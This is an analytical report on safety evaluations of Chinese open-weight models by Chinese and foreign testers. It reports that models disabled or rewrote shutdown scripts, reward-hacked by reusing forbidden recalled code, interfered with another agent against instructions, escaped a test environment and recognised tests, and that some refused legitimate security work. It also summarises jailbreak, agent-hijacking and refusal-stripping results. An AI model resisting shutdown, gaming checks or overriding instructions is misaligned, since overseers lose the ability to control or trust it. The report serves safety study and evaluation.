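The papers cover topics similar to those in Western research. *Evaluation Faking*, first published in 2025, examines whether models behave differently in safety tests. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, from March 2026, examines the gap between a model's acceptable answers and how it represents moral questions internally. The gap matters because safety training could teach a model which answers people like without changing much else, and the model might then behave badly in situations the training didn't cover.

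Two other papers show how red-teaming can lead to alignment work. *When Alignment Fails* (November 2025) describes attacks on models that control robots by combining vision, language and action. *STRONG-VLA* (April 2026) presents a training method to make such models more robust to disturbances in their visual and language inputs.

The idea with the most obvious use for China's open-weight companies came from a talk in July. Many large models consist of sub-networks, or "experts", of which only a few are active at a time. The speaker proposed concentrating hazardous abilities in particular experts so that a developer could switch off or remove those experts. A company could then keep the full model for approved researchers and publish weights without the dangerous parts. Labenz could find no accompanying paper, so it is impossible to judge how cleanly the method separates the abilities. Someone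 who downloaded the reduced model might also be able to train the missing abilities back in.

### What lab leaders and staff say

Zhou Bowen said in a 2024 speech that AI capability and safety should rise together, following a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. This became the best-known slogan in Chinese AI safety. Labenz judges that China is currently below the line and found that people in the field there did not much dispute this.

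The slogan is appealing but hard to apply, because capability and safety have no common unit and the angle of the line depends on how somebody draws the axes. A company could also claim to be on the line when its jailbreak scores improve, even if its model has become much better at hacking. The principle would constrain a developer only if the developer specified in advance which safety results it needed for each increase in capability, as a safety framework does.

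ByteDance's recruitment slogan about advancing capabilities and safety "in tandem" expresses much the same idea. According to Lianhe Zaobao, people in Seed believe that safety and alignment will decide whether models can be used on a large scale. This commercial reasoning is a dependable motive for making agents respect their permissions, because customers won't trust agents that don't, but a weaker one for studying biological risks, since most customers would never notice whether that work had been done.

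Z.ai said in its response to the Future of Life Institute's survey that it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) controllable, safe and beneficial. The company hasn't published the plan, saying that the field is developing quickly and many uncertainties remain.

Z.ai also endorsed the principles that people should be able to read and understand a model's reasoning, and that developers should be careful about penalising undesirable reasoning in training. A model penalised for writing "I will copy the answer" may stop copying, but it may also keep copying without writing it down, and then the developer has lost its best warning sign. OpenAI's answer has the same wording for the second principle, so both companies probably chose it from a list. It is still a meaningful commitment, because a future technical report could show whether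 Z.ai kept to it.

Labenz found that Chinese researchers mostly favour corrigibility, meaning that an AI system follows clear rules and accepts correction. The alternative is to give a model good character and rely more on its judgement. Labenz repeatedly asked whether anyone was trying to base a model's values on Confucian thought, and found nobody who was. One professor explained that they were all engineers and had not studied philosophy.

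At Moonshot, technicians told Colville's group that AI safety research was "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence because the company had too little compute to build it. One technician was more worried about jobs. Researchers at several other labs said they focused on the immediate problems of current models. These were the views of a few employees, but they wanted to impress their foreign visitors, so they had no obvious reason to play down their interest in safety.

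The argument about compute is weak for a company that publishes its weights, because much better-equipped organisations can train the model further. It also doesn't apply to dangers well short of superintelligence. Moonshot seems to accept this in practice, since a few months later it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability and published the scores.

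## Tests by Chinese evaluators

Some of Moonshot's technicians called AI safety research overrated, but Chinese organisations outside the labs now test Moonshot's models and those of its competitors, often without the developers' help. These are the main evaluators:

| Evaluator | What it is | Ties to developers | Publishes results by model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Runs an industry alliance's secretariat; companies register for its tests | Rarely |
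| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institute | Builds its own models | Yes |
| Concordia AI | Social enterprise | DeepSeek paid for one assessment; co-wrote a framework with Z.ai | Yes |
| Fangcun AI | Safety group with core members from Tsinghua University | No funding from DeepSeek | Yes |

Their tests are separate from the compulsory ones that a company must pass before it can file a chatbot.

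### CAICT's anonymous ratings

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 with the AI Industry Alliance, the consortium behind that year's safety pledge. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks in mid-2025 and reported in *Abandoned?* that only CAICT still published new results every quarter. The SuperCLUE group had last updated its benchmark in January 2024, and Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University had last updated Flames in December 2023.

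CAICT's most informative results are its July 2025 ratings of 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

The full report followed in November, and Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China summarised it. Non-experts got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs needed no changes to cause real harm. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

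These figures are more useful than a refusal rate because they reflect whether the code works. To judge the added danger, readers would also need to know how often the same non-experts could find working attack code with a search engine.

CAICT anonymises most of its results, so a customer can't use them to avoid the two high-risk models. But only four of the 15 models rated better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high risk. DeepSeek and Z.ai had too few models in the test to draw a similar conclusion about them.

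CAICT has occasionally named a model it tested. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on "sensitive categories". It also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model showed a 200% increase in harmful output under attack. This means the rate tripled, but it could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

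### Agents in the 2026 rounds

On 10 February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark. The original covered content, resistance to attacks, and applications. According to AI Safety in China, the new version adds agents, specific settings such as energy and finance, and "frontier safety", which includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

This was a change of emphasis for CAICT. In its November 2025 report, it had said that Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks. It had also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was severe but unlikely in the near term.

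In March CAICT invited companies to register for the first round of 2026. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publish the results. The round included coding models, AI smartphones and automated tests of agents. Registration is voluntary, so companies that expect to do poorly can stay away, and the results may make the industry look safer than it is.

CAICT has so far published results on two kinds of agent. In the first quarter it tested agents that run on users' own devices. These rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. In the second quarter it tested agents like OpenClaw, which had spread rapidly through China and prompted warnings from several government agencies. Their content was also mostly safe, apart from some false statements, but they had high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas, according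 to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*.

The agents thus did better in their written answers than in their actions. One likely reason is that Chinese companies have had years of practice with the filing tests, which consist of questions. An agent that gives polite, lawful answers may still delete a user's files if a malicious web page contains instructions to do so.

The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of version 2.0. CAICT had not announced when it would test for the full set of frontier risks, so the new categories show what it considers important more than how Chinese models perform.

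### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory focuses on the frontier risks that CAICT has only recently added to its tests. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, using the yellow and red lines of the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with monitoring.

The laboratory's first evaluation, in 2025, covered seven areas and put no model in the red zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, because they were good at influencing people. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

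*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) updates the evaluation. It covers cyberattacks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It leaves out collusion between models, as well as biological and chemical risks, for which the first edition's findings were least reassuring.

The update has more complex hacking scenarios and studies the "mis-evolution" of agents that add to their own memory and tools. For example, an agent might finish a task faster by skipping a security check, save this as a useful lesson, and then skip the check in later tasks, even though nobody has retrained the model. A safety test at release would miss this problem because it develops while the agent is in use.

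In the persuasion tests, one language model tries to persuade another. This makes it easy to test many new models, but a model that easily changes another model's answer may not be as good at persuading a person.

The laboratory also proposes and tests ways to reduce the risks. AI45Lab's *Publications* page has its safety report with interactive charts and an evaluation table for language models. This makes the results easier to use than CAICT's anonymous ratings. But the laboratory builds models itself, so it is also assessing its competitors.

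PACEbench, a separate 2025 test by the laboratory and two academic partners, gave seven frontier models more realistic hacking tasks. The models had to find the vulnerable machines in a network, combine several exploits and get past real defences. Some succeeded against a single vulnerability, but they did much worse in networks with several machines, and none got past defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion soon became outdated, as DeepSeek's own figures for V4.1-Flash show a large rise in hacking skill within one generation of models.

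Other state-backed researchers are building similar tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a frontier-risk benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI follows models over time on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The first edition, from late 2025, covered 15 Chinese and foreign developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

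The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score. It focuses on a list of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 70 for capability and 80 for safety, model B scores 60 and 50, and model C scores 55 and 60. Model C is not on the list, because B is both more capable and less safe. A and B are both on the list, because A is more capable than B but also safer. Most of the models on Concordia AI's actual list were reasoning models, which were much more capable than other models but about as safe.

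The platform also combines its results into a risk index for each area. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest index on record rose over the preceding year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early in the first three areas and then declined. The index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology, while those for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout.

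Many models were vulnerable to jailbreaks. In a test with 31 jailbreak methods, only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100, and a fifth scored below 60. GPT and Claude were the only model families that always scored above 80. Biological safeguards were even weaker. On one set of harmful questions, 35% of models refused fewer than a fifth of the questions.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August, it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". This would be a much sharper rise than the 17% to 50% in the first edition. Some of the increase could come from the new version of the platform, if Concordia AI changed the tests or the scale. Running the old models through the new version would be the best way to check.

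Crossing one of these thresholds has no automatic consequence, since Concordia AI can't block a release. It also doesn't mean that a model has crossed a red line in Concordia AI's framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

In May, Concordia AI had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This resembles the result of CAICT's agent tests, in which models had learned to avoid harmful text but not harmful actions.

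### The assessment that DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test V4 Pro 0813, an August version of its largest model. Concordia AI published the results on 26 November. DeepSeek's own V4 report contains no safety tests, and the assessment partly fills that gap.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI tested the model through an API, with and without additional guardrails, and could not see its inner workings. It compared V4 Pro with its April predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

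V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help users troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA sequences. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It was much more likely than its predecessor to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but clearly less likely than the other models.

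The safeguards were a bigger problem. Concordia AI's adaptive jailbreaks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points. Even if the largest recovery came in the area with the largest fall, the guarded model would still have scored about 18 points lower there than before the attacks.

V4 Pro also rewrote scripts meant to shut it down. It did so in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. As with R1, people who download the weights have to add their own guardrails.

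Concordia AI concludes that V4 Pro with guardrails is at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. This is good news for people who use the model through a service with guardrails, but the comparison would be unfair if the other models ran without them.

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for the test and had an interest in the result, but they agreed the fee in advance regardless of the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The published weaknesses suggest that these terms protected the evaluation's independence. Still, an evaluator may hope for more work from the same client, and DeepSeek chose which model Concordia AI tested.

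Concordia AI also has ties to Z.ai, one of DeepSeek's competitors. In the same month, Concordia AI and Z.ai published guidance on the risks of open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai. Three of the Concordia AI contributors also wrote the DeepSeek assessment, which compares DeepSeek's model with Z.ai's. Some overlap is hard to avoid because expertise on these risks is scarce in China, but a second evaluator with no ties to either company would make the comparison more convincing.

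### Fangcun's test of V4.1-Flash

Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 through the public API, without the developer's involvement. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of whether the model, acting as an agent, exceeds a user's instructions, evades human oversight or improperly influences people.

The tests ran from 4 to 25 October, according to The Straits Times, but the model came out only on 17 October. Fangcun had no early access, so it had at most nine days to test the model. It presumably spent the first two weeks on the earlier models it used for comparison. Meanwhile, V4.1-Flash-1017 became the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models.

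The new model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones involving blackmail, potentially dangerous tools and explicit permission to shut it down. Global Times reported that it approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. But it could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

In the test that drew the most attention, the model received a warning that it was about to be shut down. It disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of cases. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%.

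### What the fall from 39% to 2% means

The difference is too large to be chance, even if Fangcun ran each version of the test only 50 times, so a clear instruction strongly affects this model in this situation. That makes a fixed drive for self-preservation a less likely explanation, because a model with such a drive would have a reason to resist the instruction too. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, and it treated the shutdown as another obstacle. Fangcun's researchers lean toward this explanation, writing that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution".

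The explanation is not entirely reassuring, because a person who needs to stop an agent may not have thought to include the right sentence in its instructions. The 39% figure is therefore more relevant to careless operators, and the 2% figure to careful ones.

Even a 2% failure rate is high for a safety control that people use often, because it would mean an 87% chance of at least one failure over 100 independent shutdowns. The figure is also imprecise if there were few runs. With 50 runs, 2% would be a single failure, which is compatible with a true rate of 10%.

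The result also doesn't show that the model follows explicit instructions in general. During a long task in another of Fangcun's tests, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it. The model may be less likely to follow instructions that keep it from its goal for hours, or that it last saw many steps ago.

Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, which makes both shutdown figures harder to interpret. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown could have made the purpose of the test more obvious, so the true rate with real users may be above 2%. The tests could also have overstated the rates, because a model that thinks it is in a harmless exercise may disable a script that it would leave alone on a real company's server.

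Concordia AI also noticed frequent evaluation awareness when it ran a standard shutdown test on V4 Pro, and it advised caution about the results. Its figure of 40% without guardrails is close to Fangcun's 39%, but the two groups tested different models, so neither figure confirms the other. As a remedy, Fangcun changed the model's instructions, while Concordia AI added guardrails.

Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times that the aim was to highlight problems common to large models rather than faults specific to DeepSeek. Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, argued that developers can't rely only on alignment during training, and that agents also need outside monitoring while they run. The shutdown results support his argument, though Fangcun has an interest in it because the company sees these problems as directions for its products.

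### Access before release and developers' responses

None of these evaluators is known to have tested a developer's model before its release. Fangcun had only public access. Concordia AI published its V4 Pro assessment more than three months after the date in the model's name, so the public could not use the results to judge the release, even if testing began earlier. CAICT's registration system could let a company submit a model before launch, but no company is publicly known to have done so.

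The timing of evaluation matters most for open-weight models, because developers can't recall the weights after release. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that developers of these models should set more cautious triggers for pre-release evaluation than developers of closed models.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, recommends red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment when the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the report, as did CAICT, but it doesn't represent their employers' positions.

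DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Fangcun's findings, but it paid for Concordia AI's assessment and accepted that it could not veto the results.

No developer has publicly attributed a change in a model to any of these tests. Both Fangcun and Concordia AI found that newer DeepSeek models were safer than older ones, so DeepSeek was probably working on safety between versions. But those improvements came before the two reports, so the reports can't have caused them. Repeating the shutdown and jailbreak evaluations on DeepSeek's next release would be a better test of the reports' influence, with some new scenarios in case the company has trained the model on the old ones.

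## Tests by foreign evaluators

Evaluators outside China have mostly tested for misuse, including whether a Chinese model will help with hacking or weapons and how easily an attacker can get past its refusals. In an early test in January 2025, researchers from Cisco, a US maker of network equipment, and the University of Pennsylvania gave 50 harmful prompts to DeepSeek's R1, which blocked none of them. DeepSeek later confirmed in its own report that R1 was weak without its filter.

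*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues), a benchmark from the US data company Scale AI, uses 1,010 expert-written prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. It pairs each prompt with a harmless version to check whether models refuse too much. R1 had the highest average risk score, 78 out of 100, and almost never refused a harmless request. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14, but it refused harmless requests more often than any other model tested.

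Developers have since replaced all these models, and the tests from 2026 give a more varied picture.

### Mixed results for GLM-5.2

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), whether the model helped with hacking depended heavily on how the request was framed.

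CAISI first gave GLM-5.2 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it 10 longer tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. These tasks were not framed as openly malicious, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. The sample is small, but the result makes it unlikely that the model would refuse more than about a quarter of such tasks.

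GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models in CAISI's comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct.

GLM-5.2 did well against agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. CAISI tried 31 public attacks in a simulated office, and none worked. CAISI then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed US models.

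CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filter, but tested the US models with the filters their developers provide. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between a downloaded Chinese model and a US service. It may be unfair to Z.ai's own service, which CAISI warns could produce different results. CAISI is part of the US government and has a national interest in how American and Chinese models compare, but it published several results in Z.ai's favour, which makes the unfavourable ones more credible.

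The safety non-profit SaferAI got a worse result from the same model. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful uses), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This doesn't necessarily contradict CAISI's result, because CAISI's 30 cyber requests stated a malicious purpose, and a model can learn to refuse such requests without learning to recognise dangerous tasks when no purpose is stated.

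Refusing all such work would also hinder security staff, who build attacks on their own systems to find out which flaws need urgent repair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete its cyber test, and a company trying to test its own defences could run into the same problem. A zero refusal rate is therefore more worrying in biology, where fewer users have a legitimate need for the most dangerous details.

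### DeepSeek V4-Pro

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro for hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the two models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. AISI adds that safeguards barely interfered with its tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but not consistently enough to prevent AISI from completing the tests.

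AISI estimates that a long simulated attack on a company network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude. V4-Pro did not get as far into the network as Claude, but when attempts are this cheap, a safeguard has to work nearly every time to be much of an obstacle.

FAR.AI, a Californian AI security non-profit, tested the safeguards of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in May. For *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) used the official API to ask for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4-Pro blocked every direct request. The researchers then tried three kinds of jailbreak, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. While jailbroken, V4-Pro kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

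The jailbreaks took an attacker between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. These times are useful because an attack success rate alone doesn't show how hard the attack was. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. A skilled team might eventually jailbreak both, but the harder one would stop many more people.

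Someone had already shared the 15-minute jailbreak on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Chinese evaluator, to test the August version of V4-Pro, and those tests also found large drops in safety under attack.

Neo Research, another outside group, found that an old, well-known jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's V4-Pro but failed against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news. Resisting one old attack is a minimal standard, but the difference shows that Chinese models vary too much to be treated as one group in these tests.

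### GLM-5.3 and a competitor's test

Anthropic tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". Their attacks bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards on.

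The range covers three experiments. Two used the model as Z.ai had released it and got harmful cooperation in 64% and 92% of cases. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* explains that the 100% figure came from a version whose weights Anthropic had altered to weaken its refusals. That figure has no practical counterpart for Claude, because outsiders can't get Claude's weights.

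The altered model is still a realistic threat. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to make it. Its refusal rates on three standard sets of harmful questions fell to between 2% and 12%, and it kept most of its other abilities. Tom's Hardware notes in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that running such a large model takes a lot of expensive hardware. This route therefore suits a well-funded group better than a lone amateur.

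GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, but estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's and is considering a stock market listing, so it benefits if customers and governments come to see open Chinese models as unsafe. But in Anthropic's own report, the official version of GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did when no attack was used, according to Tom's Hardware. "Without meaningful safeguards" is thus a judgement about how the safeguards hold up under attack. CAISI's assessment supports Anthropic's view of the model's hacking ability,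 but an evaluator with no product to sell would need to repeat the 64% and 92% experiments to confirm Anthropic's view of the safeguards.

Irregular, an AI security firm, tested the official version of GLM-5.3 in 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

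Irregular also checked whether GLM-5.3 follows rules. In one set of tests, the model had to find flaws that the testers had added to open-source programs. It could do this partly by recalling the original code and comparing the two versions. GLM-5.3 used recalled code in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This broke no rule, and Irregular has seen closed models do it too.

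Irregular then forbade the model to reproduce code from memory. GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular considers this reward hacking. The finding also matters to ordinary customers, because a company that tells an agent to fix a program without touching the customer database might check only whether the program works and miss a violation.

As of September, Reuters had counted at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, hidden failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. It found no evidence that any of these agents had independently escaped their operators' control, unlike in the incidents at US companies. The lack of reported escapes is only modestly reassuring because Chinese companies are required to disclose so little.

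### Kimi and Moonshot's review

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, after its launch but before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks or carry out offensive operations.

K3 was much less capable than the best US models. In a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 attack steps, against 28.5 for the most capable US models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a test of building exploits, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so in about half of the 41 tasks. The two institutes switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison covers ability but not safeguards.

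Frontier Security, the US start-up whose K3 agent went to GitHub in August, also said that K3 lacked the necessary guardrails. Its chief executive, Yaron Singer, said this made K3 "a very good hacking model", according to The Star's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026). Frontier Security is a commercial tester and benefits from attention to such problems. A representative for the testing tool it had used, apparently from AISI, replied that the company had offered no evidence and that the problems came from how it had set up the tool (Insurance Journal, 2026). The dispute is about how K3 got out of the test environment. The claim about guardrails has better support, because AISI and CAISI had already found that K3's safeguards did not stop it.

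In the best-known case, the security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm in July and got advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, said a jailbroken Kimi would then suggest ideas on other harmful topics unprompted. Mindgard also believed hackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on the computers it runs on and launch attacks from them.

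Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later. It published its findings on 12 September but heard from Moonshot only after the BBC asked the company for comment that month, according to bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). Moonshot then said it was conducting an internal review, was in discussion with Mindgard and welcomed outside scrutiny. It told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing.

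Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it gains customers when it finds alarming faults. Ghosh notes in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that Mindgard also didn't establish whether the information Kimi gave would work. A model can give confident instructions for a weapon that would fail. Mindgard therefore showed that attackers could overcome Kimi's refusals, but not that they would learn anything useful.

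Moonshot has not published the results of its review, but tests of its next model give a rough idea of whether the review made a difference. FAR.AI tested that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, shortly after Moonshot released the weights. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% when testers tried to bypass its safeguards.

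FAR.AI wasn't trying to repeat Mindgard's test, so Moonshot may have fixed the weakness that Mindgard found. But if the review was meant to make Kimi hard to jailbreak in general, it had not succeeded by November.

The two FAR.AI figures also suggest how Moonshot could honestly report a high refusal rate even though its models are easy to jailbreak. A tester who asked K3.1 Pro 1,000 plain questions would see about three harmful answers and might consider the model safe. The question banks that China's regulator requires encourage this kind of testing.

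### Models that recognise a test

Most of these figures apply to real use only if models behave there as they do in tests. Neo Research measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and found rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6 and 17% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at nearly 80%.

A high rate of noticing tests doesn't prove that a model behaves differently when it notices one. But if models do behave better when they notice a test, good results may overstate their safety. This would apply to Kimi K2.6's resistance to the old jailbreak and to good results for Claude models that resemble Opus 4.5. V4-Pro seldom notices that it is being tested, so its failures are probably closer to its normal behaviour.

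Evaluation awareness is therefore no simple reason to think foreign tests are biased against Chinese models. Based on Neo Research's figures, it could just as easily make a US model look too good. It is also a problem for China's filing system, because a list of prepared questions on sensitive topics is easy to recognise as a test.

### What a weak safeguard says about internal testing

Developers that test their models can still release ones with weak safeguards, so these results don't show that Chinese developers hardly test theirs. In July, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading US models and looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or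 GPT-5.6 Sol. Google has a large safety staff and publishes test results, yet finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini cost only about $278.

If a model breaks easily, that is a reason to suspect that its developer didn't test seriously against attacks, but it is far from proof. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer doesn't test seriously. Suppose also that half of the developers that test seriously release models that break easily, as do 95% of those that don't. Finding that a model breaks easily then raises the chance that its developer didn't test seriously from 50% to about 66%.

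The old jailbreak that worked on V4-Pro is stronger evidence against DeepSeek's testing than the attacks that FAR.AI had to develop, because serious testers are less likely to leave open a public jailbreak that worked on their previous model. Suppose that only 10% of serious testers would do so, but 80% of other developers would. Finding such a jailbreak would then raise the chance that a developer doesn't test seriously from 50% to about 89%.

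There are at least three explanations for a weak safeguard, and different evidence would support each:

| Explanation | What the developer's records would contain | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|
| It found the fault and released the model anyway | A failed test from before the release and a decision to go ahead | A warning, a delay or a restricted feature at launch |
| It protects only its own service | Good results with the filter and bad ones without it | An attack that works on the downloaded weights but fails on the official service |
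| It didn't test against attacks | Results for plain questions only, or no results | Old public jailbreaks that still work |

Internal results with dates would be the best evidence, but no outsider has them for these models. The public evidence points to different explanations for different companies.

In August, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released a model whose safeguards Anthropic could get past 64% of the time with the weaker of its attacks. Either Z.ai's tests missed the weakness or Z.ai decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Attack success rates from before and after the two weeks would help show which.

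Z.ai published no results on agent hijacking for GLM-5.2, yet the model resisted hijacking better than its open-weight rivals. That might be a side effect of general training, but Z.ai may well have worked on the problem without saying so publicly. A lack of published results is therefore weak evidence that a developer has not worked on a problem.

The second explanation fits DeepSeek's R1, which was much safer with the company's filter than without it. It fits V4-Pro less well, because FAR.AI attacked that model through DeepSeek's own API. DeepSeek might filter its chatbot more strictly than the API, though, which outside programmers use to build their own products. An easy test would be to run the same attacks on the chatbot. If the filter doesn't explain the result, DeepSeek either never tried the old jailbreak on V4-Pro or tried it and didn't fix the problem.

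Moonshot did some testing, if its email to Mindgard is accurate. The "high refusal rate" would be much more informative if the company published the questions and said whether it had used jailbreaks. Its slow reply to Mindgard is a separate failure, because a company can test its models well and still have nobody reading the emails that report faults.

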